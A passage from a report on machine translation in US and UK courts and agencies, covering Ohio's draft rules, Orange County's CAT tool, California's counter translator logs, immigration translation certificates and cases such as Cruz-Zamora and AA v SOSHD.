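The oath is a good reason to bar an interpreting device, however accurate, until the legislature changes the law. It is a much weaker reason to bar post-editing, because the draft also required translators to take an oath, so a sworn person would still be responsible for the finished text.

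The permission also has weaknesses, because it covers websites and chatbots, where text may be harmless or very important. A court's website might give the deadline for answering an eviction claim. The draft's exclusion of writings that are "legal in nature" should cover that deadline, but the court has to notice it on the page. This is harder with a chatbot, which composes a new answer to each question, so nobody can review the answer before the user reads it. The HHS triggers depend on what the text says, which suits a web page that mixes harmless and important text better.

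The draft was also vague about reviewers' qualifications. It suggested "a qualified human translator or a proficient native speaker of the language" and set no test for either, although it specified pass marks for interpreters in detail. A native speaker who reads only the translated page cannot check it against the English.

The draft left another gap for conversations outside the courtroom. Its ban on AI interpretation applied to any "substantive legal proceeding, case, or court function". It defined a case or court function as a hearing or other appearance before a judge or court official, and classed probation services and clerks' counters separately as ancillary services. A probation officer could not give someone an AI translation of their probation conditions, but the AI rule did not clearly stop the officer from explaining them through a translation app. A separate rule sets standards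 for language help in ancillary services and may fill the gap.

A ban on post-editing is also difficult to enforce. A court that sends an order to a translation agency may never learn whether the translator started with machine output. The draft ban did not define artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether it covers a translator who looks up one difficult phrase in DeepL.

### Lower pass marks for interpreters

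Ohio's main answer to the shortage was to let more people interpret. Previously, someone who scored at least 60% but less than 70% in each section of the oral exam could work as a provisionally qualified interpreter for up to three years. The amendments made this status permanent and adjusted the passing scores. The April draft also proposed a "conditionally approved" grade for people who scored at least 55%, which Court News Ohio described at the time as being for ancillary services and minor misdemeanours. *Comments on the Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence* (2025), by NAJIT, the national association of court interpreters and translators, objected to the lower grades.

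Under the draft, a judge who could not find a certified interpreter could move down through the other grades. Near the bottom was a "language-skilled" interpreter, who needed no exam result and only had to satisfy the judge. The judge had to explain on the record what the court had done to find someone better qualified. However, a shortage of interpreters did not lift the draft's ban on software.

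That may be the right policy. An interpreter who scored 55% can still ask a witness to repeat something, and an exam score doesn't measure how often an interpreter makes errors in court. But neither the draft nor its commentary compared the weakest interpreters it would admit with the software it excluded, so it's hard to know which would mislead a defendant more often.

For written documents, the ban does little harm where courts can reuse a translation, as hospitals can with their templates. Courts can't do this with an order written for one family. If no translator is available, an interpreter can read the order aloud, but the family goes home with a copy in English. Orange County turned to software for long documents that, like these orders, concern one family.

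### Orange County's translation tool

Orange County's court tested other products before it built the Court Application for Translation (CAT) on Microsoft's Azure platform, according to Thomson Reuters. CAT translates documents in Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages in greatest demand there. It was trained on the court's own forms and notices, and on glossaries from California's Judicial Council, certified translators and certified court interpreters, according to slides for a meeting of interpreter coordinators (Arizona Courts, 2025).

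Descriptions of CAT's underlying system differ. The Arizona slides refer to a large language model, while the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* names Azure's Translator. Martos and colleagues tested Azure AI Translator in Seattle, where it did much worse in Vietnamese than in Spanish. CAT had court-specific training and translates a different kind of text, but the Seattle result is still a good reason to test the two languages separately.

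The court approved CAT as a proof of concept in May 2024 and planned to introduce it in phases. It began with educational materials and video scripts, which staff can check before anyone sees them. Juvenile court reports came next. The last phase is listed as "other court documents" in the Arizona slides, but the Cyberjustice Laboratory describes it as essays from collaborative courts, including translations from Vietnamese. Collaborative courts supervise people in treatment for problems such as addiction.

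Translating participants' essays into English would reverse the usual risk, because the judge, rather than the participant, would rely on the translation. When a court translates a report into Vietnamese, the judge still has the English original. An essay's writer may not read English well enough to notice that the translation is wrong.

Ohio would probably allow CAT to translate some of the educational material in the opening phase. But it would bar CAT from translating a juvenile court report, even if a certified translator corrected every sentence, because the report plainly affects a family's rights.

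### What CAT's tests measured

Orange County's tests gave CAT a BLEU score of 66.21 for Spanish and 63.71 for Vietnamese. BLEU measures how far the wording of a machine translation overlaps with a reference translation, normally one by a person. Software calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference (p₁), and then the shares of matching runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The score is:

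BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

Scores in the sixties are high, which suggests that CAT had picked up much of the court's preferred wording. But BLEU treats every word alike. Suppose the reference is *Su audiencia es el 13 de junio* ("Your hearing is on June 13") and the machine writes *30* instead of *13*, an error that could lead to an arrest. Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six word pairs, two of the five three-word runs and one of the four four-word runs, so the score is 49. If the machine instead gets the date right but writes *será* ("will be") for *es* ("is"), which is a perfectly good translation, the same numbers of words and runs match and the score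 is again 49.

In practice, developers calculate BLEU over a whole set of test sentences, which hides individual errors even more. In a text of 30,000 words, one wrong date would lower a score like CAT's by only about a hundredth of a point. The scores for the two languages also aren't comparable, because languages differ in how they divide into words and in how many acceptable ways there are to say the same thing. The small gap between 66.21 and 63.71 therefore doesn't show that CAT is nearly as safe in Vietnamese as in Spanish. And if the test sentences came from the same kinds of forms and notices as the training material, the scores may be a poor guide to how well CAT translates a social worker's account of a family.

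A language model also scored 400 items. It can take account of meaning, so if it compares the output with the source, it might well notice the wrong date and accept *será*. The main difficulty is that 400 items are too few to rule out rare critical errors. If each item were a randomly chosen sentence and a perfect judge found no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% (at 95% confidence). A 100-page report might have 1,500 sentences, so at that rate it would contain about 11 critical errors. A real judge would also miss some errors, as the quality-estimation models tested by Kanojia and colleagues did.

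In the remaining test, a certified translator scored two sets of translations blind, and they averaged 3.75 and 2.80. This is better evidence of quality because a professional read the text without knowing where each translation came from. The translator clearly preferred one set, but the averages don't show how often its translations went badly wrong. Twelve passages average 3.75 if nine score 4 and three score 3. They also average 3.75 if eleven score 4 and one scores 1, but that one passage might have given a parent the opposite of the report's meaning. The test also had only one scorer, so it's unknown whether another translator would have agreed.

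None of these results measures how many critical errors reach a reader. To estimate that, the court would need professionals to count the critical errors in complete reports in each language, as Martos and colleagues did with discharge sheets. It would also need to know how many of those errors its own reviewers catch.

### From one courtroom to all of them

The court had planned to try CAT on one type of juvenile report in one courtroom. On August 21, 2025, during an interpreter crisis, it extended the tool to all reports in all juvenile dependency courtrooms. Dependency courts decide whether children who may have suffered abuse or neglect can stay with their parents. The reports describe what is known about the family and, according to Thomson Reuters, typically run to more than 100 pages.

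The length of the reports helps explain the decision. An interpreter reading aloud at 120 words a minute would need more than four hours for a 100-page report with 300 words a page. Few courts could spare an interpreter for that long even in normal times. Without a translation, many parents would have to rely on a summary of a report that might determine whether they keep their children.

The consequences of an error are also less direct than with a discharge sheet. The judge and the parent's lawyer work from the English report, so a mistranslation doesn't change the evidence. Parents may protest if the report appears to contain a false claim about them, but they are less likely to notice an omission. If CAT leaves out an allegation, a parent may never tell the lawyer that it is untrue, and if CAT changes the date of a drug test, the parent may miss the test.

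How much protection parents have therefore depends on who checks the reports. The Arizona Courts slides list a completed quality check dated October 2024 to July 2025, which cannot have covered the reports that CAT translated after the August expansion. It is not clear whether a qualified translator now compares each report with the English or only checks samples, or how the programme has developed since the autumn of 2025.

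At 800 words an hour, the speed assumed earlier for discharge sheets, a post-editor would need more than 37 hours for a 100-page report. A reviewer could check 5% of it in two hours, but like any spot check, this would leave most of the critical errors in the report.

A court that turns to software because it has too few bilingual professionals is tempted to review only a sample of the output, since it needs those same professionals as reviewers. The software produces far more text than they could have translated, so each page gets less of their attention. This raises the number of sentences in the formula for errors that reach readers and probably lowers the detection rate.

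Expanding CAT may well have been better than leaving parents with English reports, but the court did so because of a staffing shortage, before a trial in one courtroom could show how accurate CAT was on real reports. A court that expects a shortage could set conditions for expansion in advance. It might have translators count the critical errors in the first 20 reports in each language, continue only in languages that stay below a set limit, and end any emergency expansion after 90 days unless the results justify it. CAT might then continue for Spanish while Vietnamese reports went back to human translators.

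Translation software also tends to be weaker in less common languages, as the Somali results in Seattle showed, but those are the languages in which courts need it most. Orange County began with its two most common languages, which made sense because they had the most users and plenty of training material. Ohio's worst shortages, however, are in languages with one or two interpreters. A court with no Somali interpreter may also have nobody who can check a Somali translation.

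### A draft for a legal translator

In its 2025 guidance, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises state courts, recommends treating machine output as a draft for a professional legal translator. This amounts to full post-editing, which Ohio bars. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation*, which uses Orange County as an example, offers advice on managing such projects. It urges courts to set up steering committees that include court interpreters, native speakers and members of the communities that will read the translations.

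That part of the advice seems sound, since a committee that included Vietnamese interpreters would be more likely to ask for separate Vietnamese results. Courts elsewhere are interested in the model. The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* describes a webinar in which Blanca Escobedo, the court's deputy chief operations officer, presented CAT, and Arizona's interpreter coordinators saw it too.

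Treating the output as a draft makes sense only if the professional will make it more accurate. Later evidence has weakened the general claim that people translate better than machines. The best model in the 2025 WMT round matched or beat the human translations in most language pairs, and the Seattle software did as well as professionals on individual Spanish sections. A court would now be wrong to justify review by saying software is always less accurate.

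The recommendation is better supported, though more clearly for some languages than others. A competent reviewer would have had many errors to correct in the Seattle software's Vietnamese translations. Errors are rarer in Spanish, and the benefit depends on whether a translator can stay alert through 100 pages of mostly correct text. Neither study used court documents or tested the guidance's proposal that a legal translator correct a machine's draft, so the evidence for that practice in court is still indirect.

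Courts that follow the guidance could produce the missing evidence with little extra work. If a court keeps the machine's draft alongside the corrected version, it can count the critical errors the translator fixed. A second translator can then check a few finished reports and count the critical errors the first one missed. From those two counts, the court could estimate how often its software makes critical errors in each language and what share its reviewers catch.

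## Live translation at California court counters

Orange County's tool translates documents, so a court can check the translations before releasing them. Between 2021 and April 2026, many California courts also used a tool called the CA Courts Translator for live conversations at their counters. It turned speech into text and translated the text, and nobody reviewed the translation before the listener acted on it.

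The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, introduced the tool because interpreters work mainly in courtrooms, while people with limited English proficiency arrive at clerks' windows and self-help centres without an appointment. The council counted 31 participating courts in 2024 and 28 in 2025, and legal aid groups found that at least 32 county courts had used the tool at some point. The council says the tool's use began in July 2021, but the legal aid groups say it began in about 2020.

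### From speech to transcript to translation

The clerk logged in and connected to a tablet on the public side of the counter. Each person could speak or type. Software transcribed speech, then translated the transcript. The tool offered more than 130 languages and dialects, using a customised Google system for Spanish and ordinary Google Translate for the rest.

A mistake in the transcript carries over into the translation. If each stage handles 95% of messages correctly, about 90% are correct after both, and a ten-message conversation has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

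The Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes the tests that led to the pilot. A working group scored products from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft from 0 to 5, and passed only perfect transcripts on to the translation stage. Google and Amazon tied for the best transcription score (3.8), and Google had the best translation score (4.0). A 4 meant that every word was right but the meaning in context was imperfect.

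Scoring the stages separately made sense because it showed which one caused errors. But the translation score covered only sentences the software had transcribed perfectly, and the testers recorded scripted English. At a real counter, the software also had to recognize speech in Spanish or Punjabi, sometimes with other clerks talking nearby. The working group recommended a pilot focused on English-to-Spanish translation in several courts, but the council released a tool with more than 130 languages.

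### Rules for a last resort

Courts were supposed to use the tool only outside the courtroom, for short, simple exchanges, and only when no other language help was reasonably available. These limits appear in slides by the National Center for State Courts, included in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025).

Staff often used the tool for more than simple questions. In an undated survey of court staff, five of the 18 respondents listed legal questions among their most frequent uses. Others used it for evictions, guardianship and domestic violence cases, and one court kept it for courtroom emergencies. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since a clerk can't tell whether a question is simple until they have understood it.

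In *Development of Training for Courts on Use of Machine Translation Tools* (2024), the Judicial Council of California sought a contractor to teach staff, among other things, when they might need a human interpreter. By March 2025, more than three years after the launch, the contractor had delivered a draft of one of six training modules.

An expert reviewed the Spanish conversations afterward to help improve the tool. According to the council's slides, the expert reviewed all of them, but the legal aid groups wrote that "some" were reviewed and that nobody checked the other languages. Neither account mentions contacting people who had received wrong information.

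### What advocates found in the logs

The tool logged each message's time, languages, transcript and translation, whether it came from the court or the public, and whether it was spoken or typed. In December 2023, legal aid advocates began requesting these logs and other records from the council and 13 county courts. They published their findings in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the council from 35 organisations.

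The advocates compared the tool's output with translations by qualified human translators. They did not report how many exchanges they examined or rate the errors by severity, and they chose their examples to argue for stricter safeguards. The letter is therefore good evidence that serious errors occurred, but it can't show how common they were.

The advocates mostly treated the tool as a single system. The logs make it possible to separate the two kinds of error in these examples:

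| What the person apparently meant | Text before translation | Translation | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a DUI" (a drink-driving case), spoken in Spanish | *tengo un DIU hay* | "I have an IUD" | Speech recognition |
| "Ask the judge to reduce the fine" | "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" | *Picar al juez para bajar la fiebre* | Speech recognition |
| "I have a DUI", typed in Spanish | *tengo un diguay* | "I have a diguay" | Translation |
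| "No contest" (a plea) | "no contest" | *no hay competencia* ("there is no competition") | Translation |

In the first example, the error began in the transcript, which the software translated correctly. The English letters D-U-I sound much like *DIU hay*, and *DIU* is the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD, a contraceptive device. A better translation system might have detected that a contraceptive made no sense in the conversation.

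The person who typed *diguay* was explaining that they could not get a driving licence for another three months because of a DUI. The clerk evidently didn't understand and told them to bring the licence "by 1:17 this date". This was probably a garbled calendar date, and the tool translated it into Spanish as a time of day.

### Errors the speakers could catch

No reviewer checked the tool's translations, but the clerk and the member of the public sometimes caught errors themselves. Eighteen seconds after the tool produced "Sting the judge", the clerk tried again, and the tool correctly translated the instruction to ask the judge to reduce the fine. The advocates called the instructions incomprehensible, but that was true only of the first message.

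In a conversation with a Punjabi speaker, a clerk spent nearly a minute trying to say what was probably "no community debts" (community debts are those a married couple shares). The tool transcribed the last word as "deaths", "deps", "deck", "deaths" again and finally "debt". The clerk presumably kept trying because the English transcript was visibly wrong. Later in the same log, the tool translated a Punjabi speaker as having "so much money" when the speaker had said the opposite. About half a minute later, it translated another message as "I have no money".

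Translation errors are harder for the speaker to catch. If the tool translated "no contest" as though it referred to a competition, the clerk would still have seen the correct English on the screen and had no reason to repeat it. The listener could have suspected an error only because a competition has nothing to do with a traffic ticket.

Sometimes the speakers gave up. In August 2021, the tool transcribed a person's words as "Honda navi" and then *No vivos handanovic*, perhaps because someone had selected the wrong language. The clerk replied, "I don't understand." When the person asked why, the clerk answered, "Because you don't make sense." The clerk ended the conversation with "We're done" less than a minute and a half after the first message. The log doesn't show whether anyone helped the person afterward without the tool.

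### Low use and a cancelled expansion

The courts' own experience was mixed. Focus groups in five courts agreed that the tool worked well for short, simple exchanges, and all participants valued being able to help someone immediately when no bilingual colleague was available. In the staff survey, ratings for quality and accuracy ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged about 7.

Those ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because clerks who needed the tool usually couldn't read the translations. One of the two 10s came from a counter where staff had not yet used the tool. Respondents could better judge convenience, and many complained that connecting the tablets was awkward.

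San Diego's court used the tool about once a month in its civil business office from 2022 until spring 2026. Clerks there preferred a telephone interpreting service, according to *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* (Sleap, 2026). Staff told the court that the software had trouble with fast speakers and that updates sometimes delayed service.

At that level of use, the tool could not have saved much money. Certified telephone interpreters cost $1.49 to $1.99 a minute, according to a 2017 commission report that the working group reprinted. One ten-minute call a month would have cost about $180 to $240 a year, while the commission estimated that a tablet would cost $400. Busier courts might have saved more, but they would also have exposed more people to errors.

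Courts stopped using the tool in April 2026, but the Judicial Council of California (2026) invited companies to supply a "next-generation voice translator solution" for courts across the state. Advocates submitted their findings on August 3 and 19. In California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), they asked the council to investigate the old tool before anyone signed a new contract.

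In October, the council cancelled the statewide plan. Sleap reported that the council gave as its reason that the service must first be reviewed for accuracy and efficiency. The advocates' criticism may well have influenced the decision too.

### Safeguards when nobody can check first

The advocates want a qualified person to review and approve all machine translation before it reaches a court user. For live conversation, this amounts to a ban, because a person qualified and present to approve each sentence could interpret the conversation instead. A court that wants to use live machine translation has to rely on other safeguards, and California tried several of them in some form.

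The instruction to keep exchanges "short" and "non-complex" left too much to the clerk's judgment. A court could instead list the permitted tasks, such as giving directions or booking an appointment, and send everything else to an interpreter. It could also have a qualified translator prepare the clerk's most common answers in advance, as hospitals can with discharge templates. That would restore prior review for those answers, but not for anything the member of the public says.

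A legal glossary would help with the clerk's remaining sentences. Twelve of the 18 survey responses ranked a glossary as the tool's most important feature. The working group recommended expandable dictionaries in 2020, but the "no contest" error occurred in November 2023.

Informed consent requires people to know that software is translating, that it makes mistakes and that the court may keep the conversation. The working group warned that stored conversations might become public records and advised the council to consider a policy on notifying users. The council later had an explanatory video in six languages, but this left out most of the languages the tool supported. Consent means little if the only alternative is to leave without help. Six survey responses mentioned that members of the public had felt uncomfortable with the tool.

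Either person should be able to ask for a telephone interpreter at any point, and a rule could require the clerk to call one after two failed messages. Under that rule, the clerk in the "Honda navi" conversation would have called an interpreter within half a minute. The rule wouldn't catch fluent mistranslations, so clerks would also need to write down dates and amounts and ask the person to repeat important instructions, although the software might mistranslate the repetition.

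Without the stored transcripts, the advocates could not have found most of these errors. But the published transcripts contain only text, so a reviewer often has to guess what the person said. Audio recordings would resolve many of these uncertainties, but would reduce privacy for people discussing violence or immigration problems. The 2017 commission suggested printing the conversation for the person to take home, which would at least let a bilingual relative or lawyer check it.

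An audit needs a random sample, because a collection of bad examples can't show how often errors occur. If a bilingual reviewer read 300 randomly chosen Spanish conversations and found critical errors in 30, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. San Diego's office would have produced only about 50 conversations in four years, so courts would have to pool their logs and audit the common languages separately.

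The working group recommended in 2020 that the council save conversations and measure errors. The 2025 slides reported courts' opinions of the tool but gave no error rate, even though an expert was reviewing the Spanish conversations. An audit can help a person who received wrong information only if the log includes a case number or another way to reach them.

The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) reports fewer than ten complaints about language access statewide in the 2024–25 financial year, based on a survey of 54 courts. Low use of the tool may partly explain this. Court users are also no better able than patients to notice errors, and someone facing eviction or a fine may have more urgent things to do than complain. A complaints route is still useful for reporting refusals and broken equipment.

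Even if a court removed its own translation tool, people would still use machine translation in the courthouse. Survey respondents mentioned members of the public using translation apps on their own phones. California Rural Legal Assistance reported that staff in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking domestic violence survivor an English restraining order packet and told her to complete it with Google Translate. When people use their own apps, the court usually has no transcript to audit and can't control what happens to the data. Telephone interpreters are the obvious alternative, but the advocates found that court staff often fail to use them even when they are available.

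## Certified translations in immigration cases and tribunals

At a court counter, nobody can check a machine translation before the listener hears it, but there is far more time to check translated immigration papers. An applicant may spend weeks gathering birth certificates, police reports and letters from witnesses. US authorities will accept a translation of these from almost anyone willing to sign a certificate.

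eCFR's *§ 103.2 Submission and adjudication of benefit requests* requires anyone who sends US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) a document containing a foreign language to include a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English. This applies to any type of document, so a school report and a written death threat need the same certificate.

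### What the signature covers

The regulation requires no exam, degree or minimum experience for translators. HHS warned hospitals that staff members' own claims of proficiency are not sufficient, but the immigration rule requires only such a claim. According to MIT's *Translations*, a page of advice on immigration documents, applicants don't have to hire a professional and may even translate their own documents, provided that someone else who understands both texts signs the certificate.

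The regulation does not require USCIS to compare the translation with the original. An officer with doubts can ask for the original document or for more evidence, and can deny the application if the reply is inadequate. But an officer who reads only English will have doubts only if something looks wrong in the English, such as a date that contradicts another document.

The regulation sets no penalty for a translator whose certificate is false, and it puts the applicant at more risk. By signing the application, the applicant certifies under penalty of perjury that all the evidence is true and correct, including anything submitted later. This means an applicant who can't read English vouches for an English translation. An honest applicant who didn't know about an error would not be guilty of perjury, but could still lose the case.

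A general criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, punishes people who knowingly and willfully make materially false statements to a federal agency. It could apply to someone who falsely claims to read Pashto, but a bilingual friend who skimmed the page and missed an error has probably committed no crime. The threat of prosecution therefore discourages lying much more than carelessness.

The immigration courts, which decide whether the government may deport someone, use softer wording. The eCFR's *§ 1003.33 Translation of documents* requires translators to certify that they are competent, but they need to vouch for the translation's accuracy only "to the best of the translator's abilities". A poor translator who tried hard could truthfully certify the second part.

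### Certifying a machine's draft

Neither regulation mentions software. The required statements concern the finished translation and the signer's competence, not the method, although the certificate has to come from "the translator", which on a strict reading excludes someone who pasted a birth certificate into DeepL. A bilingual person who compares every line with the original and corrects the errors can make these statements truthfully. The signer has to be able to read the original to do so, however good the software is.

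The rule is therefore better read as allowing a competent person to certify a post-edited machine translation, a kind of translation that Ohio's courts could not use for an order. However, the signer doesn't have to disclose the software or describe how they checked the translation.

A certificate also doesn't show that the original is genuine, since a forged bank statement can be translated accurately. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, warned in 2026 about convincing but false bank statements, birth certificates and emails. The tribunal called for particular vigilance about AI-generated documents, but added that suspected AI use is not in itself a sign of fraud and that the tools can help people who have no lawyer.

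### A chatbot's offer at the end of a letter

Another UK tribunal soon faced an apparently honest use of AI. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, the level below the Upper Tribunal, after the Home Office refused a protection claim. A witness known as YR had written a letter for the appellant that described their shared political activities in Egypt and certified that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

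Judge CJ Williams asked YR how he had drafted the letter. YR said that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an odd offer to turn the text into a formal affidavit, add notarisation language or make the wording more neutral, followed by "let me know and I can adjust it". Chatbots often end their replies with such offers. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

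The leftover sentence accidentally tested that comparison. YR is very unlikely to have written it in Arabic, so anyone matching the texts line by line should have found an English sentence with no counterpart. The daughter, the witness and the solicitors who filed the letter all missed it. The daughter may have checked her father's own paragraphs well and ignored the rest, but if she had signed a certificate, it would have looked the same however well she had checked.

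The judge noticed the problem because the sentence made no sense in English. If ChatGPT had changed "he attended meetings" to "he organised meetings", the judge would have had no such clue.

Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it. Mr Lack, who challenged YR's evidence, accepted that a person had been involved in the translation. His objection was that YR claimed more about the appellant's activities than the appellant did. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether machine translation weakens a document. First-tier decisions also don't bind other judges, so another tribunal could give such a letter less weight.

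The judge's expectations of the people filing the letter are clearer. He thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed the sentence before the solicitors did, and that a witness due to give oral evidence had not produced a statement with a Statement of Truth, the UK's standard declaration that the contents are true. Both criticisms are fair, but solicitors could meet both expectations without having anyone who reads Arabic check the translation.

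YR attended, so the judge could question him about the letter. According to an Upper Tribunal decision in another appeal involving the Muslim Brotherhood, a judge noted that some documents came without a translator's statement of accuracy. That judge gave no weight to a supporter's letter because the appellant had contradicted it and its author did not attend, problems that a certificate would not have fixed.

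### Asking to search a car

In *AA*, a translator could still compare the English letter with the Arabic if YR had kept the Arabic. The judge in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2018), a case about a traffic stop, had much less to work with.

Trooper Ryan Wolting spoke no Spanish, and Omar Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. After issuing a warning about the car's registration, Wolting asked more questions and then asked to search the car. He took Cruz-Zamora's answer as a yes and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

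Under the US Constitution, police usually need a warrant or another legal ground to search without consent. Prosecutors had to prove that this consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first version into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* But *buscar* means "to look for", so the question sounds like an offer to find the car. Translating it back into English produced "Can I find the car".

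Two professional interpreters testified that a Spanish speaker would have had to guess what the trooper meant. One counted nine times during the stop that Cruz-Zamora indicated he didn't understand. The patrol car's camera recorded him saying "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes", but moments earlier a question about something in front of the car had confused him.

The camera recorded what the two men said, but not what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could examine only a reconstruction. Google updates its software, so even if the reconstruction used the same English sentence, the Spanish might have been different that night. Because the prosecution had to prove consent, the missing record counted against it.

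Prosecutors also argued that the trooper had relied on Google in good faith, and pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. But an interpreter can notice confusion and explain the question, and Wolting admitted that one would have been more reliable. The court considered it reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. Like HHS's rights trigger, this distinction depends on how the translation will be used. The judge excluded the drugs from evidence.

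In 2017, a Texas court allowed evidence from a search in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, where the officer had used nearly the same Spanish words as Wolting, *Puedo buscar*. The drivers' behaviour mattered more than the quality of the Spanish. The officer in *Salas Antuna* first asked in English and pointed to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver opened the trunk. Wolting pointed too, but Cruz-Zamora did nothing that showed he had understood.

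Part of the Kansas court's reasoning is out of date. The court accepted the interpreters' evidence that Google Translate could not take context into account, but a current language model would probably choose a better verb if it were told that a police officer was speaking. Even with a better model, however, the record would still have been missing.

Police can avoid the problem by preparing the question in advance. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, describes a Pennsylvania trooper who used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. In 2021, an appeal court upheld the exclusion of the evidence from that search too. As with hospital templates, a translator could have checked the form once for use in hundreds of traffic stops.

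### "I" becomes "we"

The translation error in the Kansas case hurt the prosecution, but an error in an asylum case usually hurts the applicant, who has to establish the claim and can seem to be lying when a statement is mistranslated.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told interviewers she had gone through an event alone. Her written statement appeared to mention other people, and a US court rejected her asylum claim because the accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the documents in 2020, found that software had changed "I" to "we".

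In another case, a Brazilian man who could not read dictated his asylum papers into a translation app while in immigration detention. According to Context, a news site, his translator later found that the papers named the wrong city and state and that some sentences had their meaning reversed. She thinks these errors explain why his first attempts to secure release failed. He was released in May 2020, after six months. Futurism cites a *Guardian* report of another applicant, whose claim failed after a translation referred to her "boss".

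These stories are plausible, but they are anecdotes, and all of them come at least partly through one organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, which supplies human translators to asylum seekers and campaigns against relying on machines. Its translators see the cases that have gone wrong. The news reports also don't include the court decisions that would show how much a mistranslation mattered.

Accounts of even the best-known case vary. A translator interviewed on OPB, a US public broadcaster, described the change from "I" to "we" as a recent error in Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. This could be a second case or a confused account of the first. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* reports "at least one" rejected Afghan claim in the previous year.

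Two estimates of 40% also need care because neither is a measured error rate. Context reports that one of the group's translators had found problems due to machine translation in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World's article, a translator forecasts that 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if the system relied on machines. Nobody has published a measured error rate for translations in US asylum files. The products have also improved since 2023, though it is less certain how much they have improved in Pashto or Dari.

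None of these reports shows whether anyone certified the faulty translation. The Brazilian's case shows a possible gap in the rule. He spoke Portuguese and the app produced English for the form, so there may never have been a foreign-language document that needed a certificate. As worded, the translation regulations cover a letter in Portuguese but not an English statement that software has translated from speech.

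### What a certificate is worth

Translation certificates cost the government almost nothing, and an applicant can ask a bilingual friend instead of paying an agency, which matters most for languages with few professional translators. A birth certificate has perhaps a dozen names, dates and places, which a careful friend can check in minutes. The signature also identifies someone an officer or judge can question if a problem emerges.

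The certificate offers much less protection for a long account of persecution. The signer may be incompetent without knowing it, or may trust a fluent draft and barely look at the original. In either case, USCIS receives the same signed statement and can't use it to estimate what share of errors the signer catches.

A certificate would be more useful if it described what the signer did. Even a careful translator can be wrong in certifying that a translation is accurate, but translators know whether they compared every sentence with the original. Lawyers face a similar change. EIN, an immigration law service, reports that supervisors signed general statements of truth without detecting errors, and that one Upper Tribunal form now requires representatives to certify that each legal authority they cite exists and supports their argument.

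The certificate could also state whether software produced the first draft. People will hide this if they expect a judge to hold it against them. YR mentioned only his daughter until the judge asked about AI. Tribunals could encourage people to disclose it by following the Upper Tribunal's view that AI use alone is not a sign of fraud, and by asking how the person checked the output.

Random audits would give signers a reason to check. If USCIS asked qualified translators to re-examine a random 2% of certified translations, an agency that certified 100 documents a year would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one being examined. A relative who signed a single certificate would have only a 2% chance, so audits would discipline agencies more than relatives. At 800 words an hour, the speed assumed earlier for post-editing, auditing 2,000 documents of 200 words each would take 500 hours.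 The audits would also give USCIS its first measured rate of critical errors in certified translations, which it could break down by language and by whether the signer had started from a machine's draft.

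## US agencies and the translation of official information

US immigration authorities require a signed certification before they will accept a translated birth certificate. The requirements are looser when the government translates information for the public. Many state and county websites use a link to translation software to translate benefit rules and health advice, and most of the federal texts that call for human review are only advisory.

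### Vital documents

Much of the federal advice depends on the idea of a vital document. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, gives one current definition in its *Translation and Interpretation Services SIN 541930 Ordering Guide* (2025) for agencies that buy language services. A document is vital if the law requires it or if it contains information that people need to obtain federal services or benefits. This includes applications, consent forms, notices of rights and letters that need a reply, but not an advertisement for a tour of a federal agency.

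The idea helps agencies decide what to translate, since people in the United States speak more than 300 languages. Under some of the advice, agencies also use it to decide which machine translations need a reviewer. It is a less precise test than the HHS rule for hospitals, which can require review because of a single sentence.

The federal framework dates from 2000, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 13166. The order required federal agencies to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access to their services, and to ensure that the organizations they funded did the same. Progress was slow. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), fewer than half of the draft language plans that the Justice Department reviewed from 40 agencies in 2024 included quality-control standards, and more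 than a third had no provision for translating vital documents.

### The 2011 advice

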